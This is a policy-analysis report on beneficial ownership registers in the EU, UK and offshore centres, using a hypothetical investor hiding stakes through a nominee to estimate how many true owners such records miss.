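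The EU's sixth anti-money-laundering directive, adopted in 2024, sets out who may see the registers, and each country must turn it into national law. National authorities get the best access. According to Springlex's *General rules regarding access to beneficial ownership registers by competent authorities* (2024), which reprints the text, their access must be immediate, unfiltered, direct and free, and must cover the linked registers of every member state. An analyst at a German financial intelligence unit should be able to look through Spanish and Polish records without sending a request to either country, although unfiltered access may not include a copy of the whole register.

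The privileged authorities, however, are those dealing with money laundering, such as financial intelligence units, supervisors and prosecutors. An agency responsible for competition or AI would need help from one of them. Outsiders face the same limit. Lawplayer's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* reproduces the article, which covers people who can show an interest in preventing money laundering, the crimes that produce the money, or terrorist financing. They may see details such as an owner's name, month and year of birth, country of residence and nationality, and the register must not alert the company to their search. If Olsen bought her companies with lawful money and declared them badly, a researcher worried about her power would have to argue that she might be laundering money.

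The directive should make access much easier for those who qualify. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* explains that journalists and campaigners working on money laundering will no longer have to prove their interest case by case. Once a registry has accepted them, they can search the registers directly, and other member states must recognise the approval.

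Countries had until 10 July 2026 to bring in these access rules. On 25 September the European Commission sent letters of formal notice, the first step towards legal action, to 18 of the 27 member states. Seven of the 18 were also among the 11 countries the Commission wrote to a year earlier about access to ownership information, going by the list in MLex's *Eleven EU states pressed to fully implement money-laundering rules* (2025).

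In *Two months on*, Abbott Pugh (2026) checked what the 18 countries that had received letters had done by 25 November, the deadline for replying. Austria had new rules in force, with decisions on applications due within 12 working days. Greece had passed a law but not started the service. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, Bulgaria had closed a consultation and Estonia had announced a change of plan. Abbott Pugh found no new steps in the other 11. Some of the 18, including France and Luxembourg, already ran some form of legitimate-interest access, so receiving a letter did not mean that a country's register was completely shut.

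### The EU regulation of 2027

A companion regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, changes what goes into the registers and applies directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. A company must report its owners without undue delay after its creation, report any change within 28 days and check the information every year. If its owners hold it through other companies, it must describe the whole structure, including each company's name and share. Nominees must tell the company who they act for, and the company must pass this on to the register. Adair would then be breaking the law if he didn't tell the company about Olsen, but he could still hide the arrangement.

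If a company cannot identify a beneficial owner, it must say so, justify this and give the details of its senior managers. An analyst could usefully start with a list of companies that claim to have no beneficial owner. Listed companies are exempt only if the people who hold the votes have sole control and no other company or trust is part of the structure.

The regulation also requires some companies from outside the EU to file before they buy land or win a public contract, and in some higher-risk cases before they open a bank account. The rule on public contracts would help reveal a minister who secretly owns part of a firm that sells AI to the ministry, but not if the firm reported every owner except the minister.

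The ownership threshold for declaring someone moves from more than 25% to 25% or more, according to the Polish law firm KG Legal. Better Regulation's *Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024) explains that companies multiply the shares along each ownership chain and add up the results. If Olsen owned 8% of a haulier directly and 60% of a holding company that owned another 30% of it, her stake would be 8% plus 18% (60% of 30%), or 26%, and the haulier would have to declare her.

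The Commission may set a lower threshold for types of company it considers high-risk. According to Springlex (2024), this threshold can be at most 15%, unless the Commission concludes that a higher figure below 25% would be more proportionate. KG Legal mentions mining as an example and gives 10 July 2029 as the date for the decision. At 15%, each of Olsen's 20% stakes in such companies would appear in the records. But the Commission has to weigh the risk of money laundering, and there is no obvious reason to expect the businesses that matter for hidden power to be the ones that attract launderers.

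### Privacy and the court's later rulings

Two more judgments in 2026 showed how far the Court of Justice would take its reasoning on privacy. In May it upheld access for people with a legitimate interest, after Italian trust companies objected to disclosing the owners behind a *mandato fiduciario*, an arrangement in which a client hands over the management of property without giving up ownership. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Anti-money laundering* (2026) explains that such access respects the Charter because it pursues an important aim proportionately. Italy could treat the arrangement as similar to a trust, even though the client keeps ownership. Chambers of commerce could decide whether to exempt owners who face risks such as kidnapping or blackmail, even though they are not courts, as long as an owner they refuse can get temporary protection from a court.

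The ruling of 3 September 2026, in Case C-798/24, reached the opposite result for a different kind of record. Latvia published the details of every shareholder in its public limited companies, including small ones. Seventeen minority shareholders complained to Latvia's constitutional court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. The Court's *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all* (2026), a press release on the judgment, lists the published details as names, identification numbers, identity document details, contact and email addresses, and the number and value of shares. Anyone could download all of this without giving a name.

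The Court held that EU company law did not require Latvia to publish small shareholders' details and that EU data protection law did not allow it. Latvia had offered three justifications. The first was a transparent business environment that protects people who deal with a company, but the Court thought that small shareholders' details did nothing for them. The second was fighting money laundering and terrorist financing, and the third was enforcing sanctions. The Court found that less intrusive means would do for both of these aims, such as limiting access to people with a legitimate interest. It added that, for sanctions, Latvia could publish only the details of shareholders on a sanctions list.

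In describing the harm, the Court said the data could reveal a person's wealth and "the economic sectors and specific undertakings in which he or she invests". An analyst looking for Olsen would want to build that same profile. The judgment was about publication, so authorities could probably still build it. But an official system that profiled every shareholder in a country would also interfere with privacy, and a court would presumably ask whether the danger justified it. With no test to show that the method works, the government would have a weak case.

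Campaigners think the Court has the balance wrong. Transparency International EU argues that companies operate in public and rely on systems the state provides, that registers do not reveal anyone's net worth, and that owners can usually give a work address. It also says there is no evidence that disclosure has caused privacy problems. Knobel, of Tax Justice Network, adds that Latvia, the UK, Ecuador and New Zealand published shareholder data for decades without evidence of misuse. The Court holds that disclosure can interfere with private life even without proof that anyone was inconvenienced. That is reasonable as a definition of interference, but evidence of harm surely bears on whether the interference is justified.

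Knobel's stronger argument is that legitimate-interest tests work badly in practice. Argentina's company registry introduced one when a former vice-president came under investigation, and then turned away the journalists and legislators who were investigating. The EU had dropped its own test in 2018 because it worked badly. But when the Latvian court said that its registry might not be able to judge who has a legitimate interest, the Court of Justice replied that practical difficulties could not make full publication strictly necessary.

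Shareholder lists also matter for finding control. Knobel points out that if two shareholders with 49.5% each fall out, the person with the remaining 1% decides every vote. Investigators also can't rule out a small shareholder without checking that they hold no more through other companies. Both points support collecting the data for early warning, but they don't establish that everybody should see it. Knobel also argues that a shareholding reveals little about someone's wealth, and later that a small one can help tax officials work out how rich someone is. Both can be true of different companies, but the second makes the Court's worry look reasonable.

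Closing the lists to the public weakens a check on officials, a drawback the Court did not weigh heavily. Officials may miss a pattern in the lists, lack the staff to follow it up, or work for the person concerned. Under the Court's approach, outsiders can act as a check only after persuading an official to give them access.

### The British Virgin Islands and the Crown Dependencies

Olsen could put Quill Holdings in an offshore centre such as the British Virgin Islands, a place that registers many companies for people who live and do business elsewhere. Companies there must report owners of 10% or more to the registrar, a lower threshold than Britain's or the EU's, and update the information within 30 days of a change. But the public cannot search the records. In a letter of February 2026, the UK government said the territory was working towards opening its register to people with a legitimate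 interest on 1 April 2026. This was part of a wider British push for openness. Gibraltar, Montserrat and Saint Helena already had public registers, and the Cayman Islands had one with a legitimate-interest test.

The Crown Dependencies are Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, self-governing islands for which Britain does not normally legislate. They promised public registers in 2019, then paused the plan after a legal challenge in the EU. According to Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (2026), none had introduced even legitimate-interest access by 23 November 2026. The UK government says that the 2022 judgment does not apply directly to the overseas territories or the Crown Dependencies, and that public registers there can comply with human rights law.

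The islands' own authorities and regulated businesses can see the records. The islands plan to consider other requests one at a time, and only from journalists, civil society organisations and businesses that run customer checks. The information would leave out past owners and when people became owners. An approved journalist could learn that Olsen owns a Jersey company but not when she bought it, and so could not tell whether her holdings were growing. In Jersey and the Isle of Man, owners might also be able to find out who had asked about them.

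### Large stakes, mergers and foreign investment

Some records come from the purchase itself, and may catch a buyer whom the ownership registers miss. They mostly cover large deals.

In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it publicly, within five business days if they want to influence the company. The EU threshold is also 5%, though some member states set it lower, and holders have four trading days to tell the company. Britain's threshold for UK companies is 3%, and holders have two trading days. Holders who agree to act together must generally combine their stakes. These thresholds are far lower than 25%, but they too apply to each company separately.

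An American rule partly fills that gap. Investment managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares must publish a list of their holdings every quarter, including fairly small ones. An early warning needs to track holdings across companies, and these lists come closer to allowing that than any ownership register. But they name the manager and often don't show whose money is invested. They also leave out private companies, where someone like Olsen would be buying.

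Competition authorities see many private deals before they happen. In 2026 buyers generally had to notify US authorities of deals worth more than $133.9 million, subject to company size tests and some exemptions. The main EU test applies when the companies have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. In Britain, notification is voluntary for most deals, and the turnover threshold for a CMA review is £100 million. A haulage firm with thirty lorries is far below all of these thresholds. US filings are also confidential, and even officials who can read them look for harm to competition within a market.

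Foreign-investment screening lets governments block purchases that threaten national security. In the United States it covers foreign buyers, and filing is mandatory for only some deals, such as certain purchases of companies with critical technology. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 on a revised regulation that would require every member state to screen foreign investment in some sensitive sectors.

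The British law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, is more useful here. It applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones and has no minimum deal size. A buyer must get approval before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive sectors, including artificial intelligence, data infrastructure and defence. There were 17 such sectors when the law took effect in January 2022. The government can also examine purchases in other sectors that give the buyer only material influence. So one office in London should hear about every small AI or defence company that Olsen tries to buy, and could notice the third or fourth. It would probably not hear about her hauliers, and it would see only the ownership that she reports.

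### What an honest buyer could leave out

Someone building stakes in several sectors could stay out of many of these records without lying. The table shows how, though it leaves out control through contracts and loans, which rarely produces a filing.

| Record | Who appears | Deadline for changes | Who can search in bulk | What a buyer in several sectors could lawfully leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
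| US ownership database | Non-US owners of foreign companies registered in a US state, at 25% or with substantial control | 30 days | Treasury staff; federal agencies that give reasons | Anything held through a US company, and any owner who is a US person |
| UK register of significant control | Holders of more than 25%, or people with other control | 14 days | Anyone | Stakes of 25% or less without other control |
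| UK shareholder lists | Every legal owner | Once a year | Nobody, without collecting the filings one by one | The person behind a company or nominee |
| UK Register of Overseas Entities | Owners of foreign companies with UK land, at more than 25% or with other control | Once a year | Anyone, except for trust details | Foreign companies that own no UK land |
| EU ownership registers | Usually holders of more than 25% now, and 25% or more from July 2027 | 28 days from July 2027, national rules until then | Anti-money-laundering authorities, to varying degrees; approved outsiders may have to search entry by entry | Stakes below the threshold without other control |
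| British Virgin Islands register | Holders of 10% or more | 30 days | Local authorities | Stakes below 10% without other control |
| Crown Dependencies registers | Generally holders of more than 25% | About two weeks to a month, depending on the island | Local authorities | Stakes of 25% or less without other control |
| Large stakes in listed companies | Holders above 5% in the US, from 5% in the EU and from 3% in the UK | Two to five trading days for most active investors | Anyone | Smaller stakes, and all private companies |
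| Merger notifications | Buyers in large deals | Before the deal closes, where notification is compulsory | The competition authority | Small purchases in unrelated markets |
| Investment screening | Foreign buyers in the US and EU; any buyer of more than 25% in sensitive UK sectors | Before the deal closes, where notification is compulsory | The screening authority | Ordinary businesses such as haulage, and most domestic purchases outside the UK |

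## Estimating how many owners are missing or false

A buyer could use every gap in that table without lying. Olsen has gone further by declaring only five of her forty companies. Judging how well a warning system would work requires at least a rough estimate of how many owners like her are missing from the records.

False owners are hard to count because a false filing can look just like an honest one. If a company doesn't file, an official can find it by comparing the register with another list of companies. But if Ferris Freight names Adair as its owner, with his real address and date of birth, the entry looks like that of any accountant with a small business. A researcher can tell that it is false only by knowing who really owns the company. Partly for this reason, Riccardi and Carenzo (2023), in *Behind the curtain*, didn't simply count the firms that have a declared owner. They measured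 warning signs, such as long ownership chains, across more than 100 million firms.

The truth about who owns a company sometimes comes out through leaks, prosecutions or researchers who pose as customers. But leaks and prosecutions mostly expose owners who were careless or unlucky, and nobody knows how many others remain hidden.

A single rate of evasion would also combine problems that need different remedies. Ferris Freight might never file, file without naming a person, or name Adair instead of Olsen. Or Olsen might hold 20% with no other control, in which case the company could truthfully leave her out. Fines might persuade a company to file, but only a change in the law would put a 20% holder on the register.

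### Companies that never file

The best figures come from Britain's Register of Overseas Entities, which covers foreign companies that own UK land. The Land Registry separately lists the foreign companies that own property in England and Wales, so researchers can see which of them have not registered.

The deadline for registering was 31 January 2023. Transparency International UK's *Through the Keyhole* (2023) counts 19,790 entities on the register the next morning, or 61% of the 32,440 that the government expected. It also matches names against the land records and estimates that about 14,500 companies had not registered, which would be nearly half of those required to. The government's figure implies that fewer than 13,000 were missing. Many of the missing companies were probably just late.

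Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023), in *Catch me if you can*, made the same comparison with data from 1 August 2023 and examined the mismatches more closely. They started with 5,500 foreign owners in the land records that they could not find on the register. Some had bought before 1999 and were exempt, and others had since sold. A misspelt name could also make a registered company look missing, because the two databases share no identification number. The researchers checked 100 of the missing owners by hand and found 13 of them on the register. After allowing for all this, they estimated that between 3,400 and 4,900 companies had broken the law, or 12% to 17% of the foreign companies that owned property.

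*Who secretly owns Britain?* (Tax Policy Associates, 2026) reports that the rate had fallen to 8% by January 2026. It presents this as a share of companies, but its counts add up to about 98,000, close to the number of properties, so it seems to count a company with many properties many times. One Singaporean company, whose directors went to prison for fraud, accounts for more than 1,000 of the 8,162 unregistered entries.

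The rate is 9% for properties that foreign companies bought before 2023 but 1% for those they bought in 2025. Tax Policy Associates suggest that conveyancers, who handle the legal side of property sales, now remind buyers to register, and that lenders insist on it. Fines probably mattered less, since the authorities issued 444 in the first two years and collected 14. If Olsen buys shares in a haulier with her own money, there may be no conveyancer or lender to prompt registration.

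For ordinary domestic companies, the evidence comes from countries that keep both a central list of shareholders and a register of beneficial owners. *Leveraging shareholder data for beneficial ownership transparency*, by Open Ownership, which campaigns for such registers, compares the two in Estonia and Zambia using data from February 2026. In Estonia, 5% of companies with shareholder records had no entry in the owner register. About 7% of individual shareholders held more than 25% of a company but appeared nowhere in the owner register. Some of these shareholders may have been exempt or filed late, so the 7% isn't a rate of lawbreaking.

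The Estonian comparison would also miss Olsen, because it checks only whether each person appears somewhere in the owner register. She has declared five companies, so she would count as present. An analyst would have to compare the registers company by company to catch her.

Zambia's records are much less complete. Recent estimates are that 38% to 44% of companies had filed, and Open Ownership could match only 19% of companies in the shareholder records to an entry in the owner register. Some of the rest may be inactive or exempt. Zambia has since changed its law and is rebuilding the register, so these rates may soon be out of date.

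The United States has no comparable figure, because a judge blocked the rules shortly before the main filing deadline and the Treasury then stopped enforcing them against American companies. The number of reports FinCEN had received by then would not show how many of the missing owners meant to hide and how many were waiting for the courts. Riccardi and Carenzo had some ownership information for 76% of the American firms in their data, but that figure measures what a commercial database had collected by the end of 2021, before anyone had to file.

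### Filings that name nobody

Luxembourg opened its register in March 2019. The public could search it only by company name, so the French newspaper Le Monde copied the whole register, and OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, made it searchable by owner. They called the project OpenLux. OCCRP's *Shedding Light on Big Secrets in Tiny Luxembourg* (2021) reported that a year after the register opened, only 52% of the country's 124,045 companies had declared a real owner. Luxembourg's government said the figure was about 88%.

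The two sides may have been counting different things. About 40,000 companies had nobody above the 25% threshold and so had no owner to declare. The authorities said that another 26,000 were breaking the law, and had been passing their details to prosecutors. These figures don't quite fit the 52%, which would leave about 60,000 companies without a declared owner, not 66,000. The 26,000 were 21% of the register, which is probably the best estimate of the share of companies breaking the law.

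Tax Justice Network's *EU court returns EU to dark ages of dirty money* makes a harsher claim from the same data, that nearly a third of companies on the register "listed fictitious beneficial owners". A footnote to the press release explains that these were company administrators, and OCCRP found administrators listed by default for almost a third of companies. An administrator is a real person, and a company may lawfully name one if nobody passes the threshold. Some of these companies were breaking the law, but the data don't support the claim that a third of Luxembourg's companies invented an owner. The distinction matters less for early warning, because an administrator's name doesn't help an official find Olsen, whether or not the company was allowed to list it.

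Transparency International and the Anticorruption Data Collective, a group of researchers and journalists, did a rough cross-check using 719 investment funds registered in both Luxembourg and the United States. Of these, 112 had reported beneficial owners to the American securities regulator, but only 17 of those 112 had reported any in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg government replied that the two sources were not comparable. Differences in the rules could explain part of such a large gap, but probably not all of it.

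These figures are more than five years old. Luxembourg took its register offline after the EU court's November 2022 ruling, so journalists could not simply repeat the exercise.

The British figures are newer. In January 2026, Tax Policy Associates found that 10% of the foreign-owned properties belonged to companies that had registered but said they had no beneficial owner. Another 5% belonged to companies that named only a foreign company, and 21% to companies that named only trustees. Subtracting these and the 8% whose owners never registered leaves 56% with a named individual. That share may be too high, because nobody checked whether the individuals were the real owners.

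A company that declares no beneficial owner may be telling the truth, for example if it has five equal shareholders, but an official can't easily tell it from one that is lying. When a foreign company names an owner, a regulated professional must verify the owner's details, but Advani and colleagues point out that this check does not cover a statement that there is no owner. Only 1% of the foreign companies that did not declare an owner in 2023 were listed on a stock market, where large shareholders must identify themselves.

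Of the properties bought before 2023, 9% have no declared owner, compared with 19% of those bought in 2025. Tax Policy Associates suspect that weak enforcement has encouraged false statements. That is plausible, but the increase could also come from a change in buyers, such as more investment funds with many small investors.

Of 201 professional trustees that appeared as owners, 181 had never disclosed an individual behind them. Many trustees argue that someone who directs one trust need not be listed, because that person does not control the whole trust company, which may manage hundreds of trusts. Tax Policy Associates think the law requires the company to name that person, and understand that the government agrees. Until this is settled, an owner can follow reputable legal advice and still stay hidden behind a trustee.

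Most of the gaps in the British records come from the rules themselves. Advani and colleagues found that information about the owners of 71% of 152,000 properties was missing or closed to the public in August 2023, but the figure fell to 31% under the government's narrower view of what the register was for. Officials could see some of the information closed to the public and could use it in a warning system. In LSE's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous*, one of the researchers, César Poux, acknowledges some rule-breaking but blames badly drafted law for most of the gaps.

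Hidden owners are also harder to identify when the asset is small. Tax Policy Associates could usually work out who was behind the most expensive properties, because the sales had made the news, but could rarely do so for smaller ones. Someone buying up haulage companies with thirty lorries each would be similarly hard to identify, because the press doesn't cover sales of that size.

### False names and nominees

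Only someone who knows the truth can expose a false name, so the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as dishonest customers. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* describes their experiment, Global Shell Games. In 2011 and 2012 they sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 company formation firms in 180 countries. Each email came from an invented consultant who wanted a company that would limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential. He asked which identity documents he would have to supply. Under the international standard, the firm should have asked for a certified copy of photo identification.

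Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including the 22% who asked for none. Most emails got no reply. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that 8.7% of all approaches led to an offer of a company with no identification. A customer would have had to try about 10 agents in the rich countries of the OECD to get such an offer, but more than 25 in offshore centres, which were stricter despite their reputation. In the United States most agents ignored the emails, but 274 of the 660 who answered asked for no identification.

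The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. This time 10% of approaches led to an offer that required no identification, and about a quarter of the agents who replied made such an offer. Among agents who agreed to do the work, the share that wanted no documents rose from about 30% to 40%. That increase may not be real, because the researchers used a longer list of agents and compiled it differently. But the results showed no sign that a decade of new laws had made anonymous companies harder to buy.

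These rates measure how easily a customer can find an agent who doesn't check, not how many existing companies have false owners. The average hardly matters to a determined customer. If 10% of agents will make the offer and each decides independently, someone who emails 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.9^20). An AI agent could send hundreds of these emails in an afternoon, although a patient person could send 20 without help.

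The researchers stopped before buying anything. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), who analyse part of the first round in *Anonymous shell companies*, defend this by citing an earlier study in which one of them followed 45 agents to the final step and none changed its requirements. They also note that they found most agents through internet searches, and that agents who keep a lower profile are probably less careful, which would make the true rate worse than the measured one.

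The experiment could also understate the problem because someone with a willing nominee doesn't need a careless agent. An agent who follows the rules perfectly asks for a passport, and Tom Adair can supply his own. The check would confirm that Adair exists, but the agent would have no reason to suspect that he had promised to vote as Olsen told him.

Banks are supposed to look more closely, but they may not make up for careless agents. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed shell companies and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. Some companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The banks treated them almost alike, although the rules require more scrutiny of riskier customers. The amount of money on offer also made little difference. The study shows that banks judged risk badly, but it does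 not measure how many would accept an anonymous customer.

The grades that the Financial Action Task Force gives each country are a poor guide to how many owners are missing. Allred and colleagues found that a country's grade on beneficial ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in how agents there behaved. Findley and colleagues used a broader score for the laws on paper, which explained 17%. They call that relationship fairly strong, but it leaves most of the differences between countries unexplained. Riccardi and Carenzo found more opaque ownership in countries with better grades, though their measures also count the complicated structures of honest multinationals.

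Journalists at Le Monde and OCCRP read Luxembourg's register and found dozens of declared owners who were children, dead people or obvious proxies. Dozens among 124,045 companies is less than 0.1%, but these were the most obvious cases, and a nominee like Adair would not have stood out.

The second round of emails ended before the task force tightened its standard in 2022. Britain has since begun to verify owners' identities, and from July 2027 nominees in the EU must reveal whom they act for. The experiment can't show whether these changes will work. Identity checks should remove invented people from the records, but they would not affect Adair.

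### Stakes just under the threshold

Tax Justice Network says that criminals deliberately exploit ownership thresholds. This is easy to believe, but the organisation offers no measurement.

Riccardi and Carenzo used a commercial database of 103.5 million firms, as it stood at the end of 2021, to count owners with stakes between 24.9% and just under 25%. On average across countries, 0.04% of owners were in this range. Austria had the highest rate among the larger samples, at 0.23%, followed by Malta and Portugal. Six of the top ten countries were EU members, where 25% was the usual threshold.

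This might show that a few people are avoiding declaration, but not how many. Some stakes will fall in that range by chance, so an analyst would need to compare it with similar ranges nearby to find an excess. The range is also poorly placed, because where the law covers only holders of more than 25%, as it did in much of Europe, an avoider could hold exactly 25%. Avoiders who did so would be very hard to tell apart from the owners of ordinary four-way partnerships. The count would also miss anyone who stayed well below the threshold, at 20% for example.

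The Estonian data give a better idea of how many people the threshold leaves out. Some 10,000 people, about 4% of individual shareholders, held stakes of 25% or less and appeared in the shareholder records but not in the owner register. Nearly all of them were probably ordinary minority investors. Like the other Estonian figures, this one excludes anyone who had declared at least one company, so it would miss a person who had declared one large stake and also held thirty small ones.

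Staying under the threshold can limit a buyer's power, because a 20% holder may have little say if somebody else owns the other 80%. It suits a buyer who is content with material influence or has a private agreement with other shareholders. Such an agreement could count as control and oblige the company to declare the buyer. Leaving the buyer out would then be a false filing.

### Ordinary owners and determined ones

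Most of these rates describe ordinary companies, many of them late, confused or badly advised. Olsen is trying to hide, so she would probably file on time and name Adair. A missing filing is the easiest kind of evasion for officials to find, and it might lead them to ask about Ferris Freight. So a careful owner who wants to hide might be less likely than average to skip the filing, but far more likely to give a false name.

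But many people with something to hide are careless enough to give their real names. The OpenLux journalists found members of the 'Ndrangheta, an Italian mafia, among the declared owners in Luxembourg, and Transparency International UK found politicians whose London property had not been public knowledge. An estimate that assumes everyone with something to hide gives a false name would be too pessimistic.

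The table gives a range for each kind of loss. Each rate applies only to the companies left after the rows above it, and the section on setting the alarm combines the rates into a detection rate. The three estimates for filings that name nobody use the British properties whose owners had registered in January 2026. The low estimate counts only companies that declared no owner, the middle one adds those that named only a foreign company, and the high one adds those that named only trustees.

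"Measured" means that somebody counted cases, but in a different setting from the one an early warning would face. The assumed figures are guesses. The middle estimate for false names uses the share of agents in the second round of emails who asked for no documents. That share measures the opportunity to give a false name, so it could be far from the real rate. The high estimate assumes a determined owner who makes a mistake in one company out of ten.

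| Kind of loss | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filing, as a share of companies that should file | 1% (measured: foreign companies' UK property purchases in 2025, Tax Policy Associates) | 8% (measured: all UK property of foreign companies, January 2026, Tax Policy Associates) | 60% (measured: estimates for Zambia, Open Ownership) |
| A filing that names no individual, as a share of filings | 10% (measured: UK, January 2026) | 16% (measured: UK, January 2026) | 39% (measured: UK, January 2026, including trustees) |
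| A false or nominee owner, as a share of filings that name someone | Under 0.1% (measured: obvious cases in Luxembourg, OCCRP) | 25% (assumed) | 90% (assumed) |
| A true filing that omits an owner below the threshold, as a share of owners | 0.04% (measured: stakes from 24.9% to just under 25%, Riccardi and Carenzo) | 4% (measured: individual shareholders in Estonia, Open Ownership) | 50% (assumed: a buyer who keeps half of all stakes small) |

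## Checking that a declared owner is real

Registrars increasingly check the names that companies file, and in November 2025 Britain made identity checks compulsory for the people who run and own its companies. These checks can expose an invented owner, but not a real person, like Adair, who stands in for somebody else.

### Identity and status

The FATF standard requires countries to have evidence of an owner's identity and of their status, meaning that they really own or control the company. Identity is much easier to establish. Open Ownership's *Sufficiently detailed beneficial ownership information* sets out three levels of identity assurance that the World Bank uses. At the lowest level, people state who they are, as they do when they open an email account. At the middle level, somebody checks an identity document against an authoritative source and confirms the person's address, remotely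 or face to face. At the highest level, people must appear in person or over a supervised link and give biometric data, such as a face scan. FATF guidance suggests a minimum close to the middle level.

To confirm that a declared owner is real, a registrar needs to know what the person holds, how much of it, since when and through which other companies. The British ownership register doesn't show whether a stake is held directly or through other companies, and it gives the size only as a band, such as 25% to 50%. If three people each declare a stake in that band, the entries look the same whether their stakes add up to 78% or an impossible 140%.

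Suppose Ferris Freight declares Adair as its only beneficial owner, and he passes the identity check. If a clerk then opened the company's shareholder list, it would show Adair with 30% and Quill Holdings with 70%. If Quill were British, its own list would name Olsen, so the clerk could expose the false filing in a few minutes. But Olsen could put Quill's shares in Adair's name too, with a private agreement that he holds them for her. Then every document the registrar has would support the false filing, and only the agreement, or money passing from Adair to Olsen, would contradict it.

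Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, list the usual methods of verification: automatic checks that a form is complete, sworn declarations by company representatives, checks by authorised professionals, and reports from banks that notice a discrepancy. Open Ownership notes in its summary of the research that most of these can only catch contradictions within one company's record. Adair's record contains no contradictions, and his bank might notice the payments to Olsen only if it was looking for them.

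### Willing nominees

Fraudsters already use real people in this way. Open Ownership's *Leveraging information about ownership networks to improve taxation* describes a British court case about mini umbrella companies, tiny companies whose operators shut them down without paying the right tax. One UK national signed incorporation papers for money and was listed as the beneficial owner of nine of the companies, until somebody else took over the role without this person's knowledge. The later directors and shareholders lived in the Philippines. The UK national would presumably have passed an identity check. Investigators made their case partly by interviewing the listed owner. The companies also had suspiciously similar postcodes, naming patterns and ownership.

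Before Parliament passed the law introducing identity checks, Tax Policy Associates' *Companies House is a giant fraud robot* (2023) warned that the law would not end "muppet director" fraud, in which someone lends their name to a company that other people run.

An identity check might achieve little against nominees, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 25 of 100 filings name a false owner, the middle guess in the table of losses above. Of those 25, suppose 5 use an invented or stolen identity and 20 use a willing nominee. A perfect identity check would remove the 5 and leave 95 filings, 20 of them false, so the share of false owners would fall only from 25% to 21%. The 5-to-20 split is another guess, but once checks begin, anyone who still wants a false owner has a good reason to choose a nominee.

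Identity checks do make nominees harder to use for someone with many companies. Each person who passes the British check gets a personal code, so if Adair stood in for Olsen at all 35 of her hidden companies, Companies House could see that one accountant owned 35 companies in several unrelated sectors. If Olsen instead used 35 different people, each with the same 1% yearly chance of talking as the managers in the earlier calculation, the chance that at least one of them talked would be about 30% a year (1 − 0.99^35). That overstates her risk, because a nominee who knows about only one company can't reveal much. Still, AI can do a manager's work but has no passport, so compulsory checks would make Olsen involve some people she could otherwise replace with AI, as long as AI can't convincingly fake a person.

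### Britain's first year of compulsory checks

The British rules took effect on 18 November 2025. People can verify their identity through GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service, or through an authorised agent. According to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), a new company cannot form until its directors have verified their identity, and its beneficial owners then have 14 days to do the same. Existing directors had to verify by the due date of their company's next confirmation statement, a yearly filing in which a company confirms that its details are up to date. Those due dates ran until 17 November 2026. Owners who were also directors got 14 more days. Other existing owners had to verify in the first 14 days of their birth month, according to Linklaters' *What company law changes are happening on 18 November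 2025*.

*Enforcement and Evasion in Beneficial Ownership Registers* (Bomare, Collin and Nappert, 2026) examines how companies and individuals responded when the verification requirement became binding, including whether companies tried to delay verification and which agents did the checking. The requirement raised the verification rate by 46.2 percentage points among beneficial owners who were also directors, and by between 12.8 and 53.0 points among directors.

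The legal duty made a large difference, and the researchers conclude that it made the register meaningfully more reliable. But the 46.2-point figure is for owners who are also directors. Someone who wants to stay in the background would avoid becoming one, since directors appear on the public record and sign the accounts.

The researchers also found companies trying to avoid the checks. A company that filed its confirmation statement early, before the requirement began, would not owe another for up to twelve months, and its directors could put off verification until then. Companies became 5.4 to 12.6 percentage points more likely to use this loophole, some kinds of company more than others. The researchers recommend that Companies House treat such early filing as a sign of risk.

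Early filing would be a weak sign on its own. If the increase applied to all of the roughly 5.5 million companies on the register, it would amount to about 300,000 to 700,000 companies, too many for most to be hiding anything. An accountant might file early for every client to avoid a rush. The loophole has also mostly closed, because a year has now passed. But Companies House still has the filing dates, which could be useful when combined with other clues.

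The study's results on authorised agents are more worrying. Authorised agents are businesses, typically accountants and solicitors, that are already supervised under money laundering rules. They pay £55 to register, according to the government page *Tell Companies House you have verified someone's identity*. An accountant like Adair could become one. Bomare and her colleagues scored the agents for risk and found that the riskiest tenth had carried out 40.7% of all delegated checks on beneficial owners based abroad.

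A tenth of the agents could do much more than a tenth of the work simply because some are large firms. But Bomare and colleagues also found that higher-risk agents did a larger share of the checks on foreign-based owners than of those on owners in Britain, which size alone would not explain. A high score doesn't prove that an agent's checks are bad, but price, language or leniency probably draws so many foreign owners to these firms. Olsen would need only one lenient agent, and the shell company experiments suggest that finding one would not take long.

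Companies House plans a further check on the people who submit filings and will require the businesses that file for others to register as authorised agents. ICAEW's *Companies House* (2026), an update from a professional body for accountants, reports that neither change will happen before November 2027.

### Who has complied and who hasn't

According to Companies House, the scheme had verified more than 12 million appointments by its first anniversary, and about 90% of live companies had complied. (An appointment is a role, so one person with three directorships counts three times.) The checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data, or about six for every thousand appointments. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) puts compliance at 88.1% of companies on 11 November, with a further 11.4% on a route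 to compliance or enforcement.

Geary (2026), in *Millions of directors still unverified*, reports that by the end of June 55% of directors had given Companies House proof of their verified identity, but only 42% of beneficial owners had. These percentages cover the requirements linked to the confirmation statement, so they may be a poor guide to verification among owners who aren't directors.

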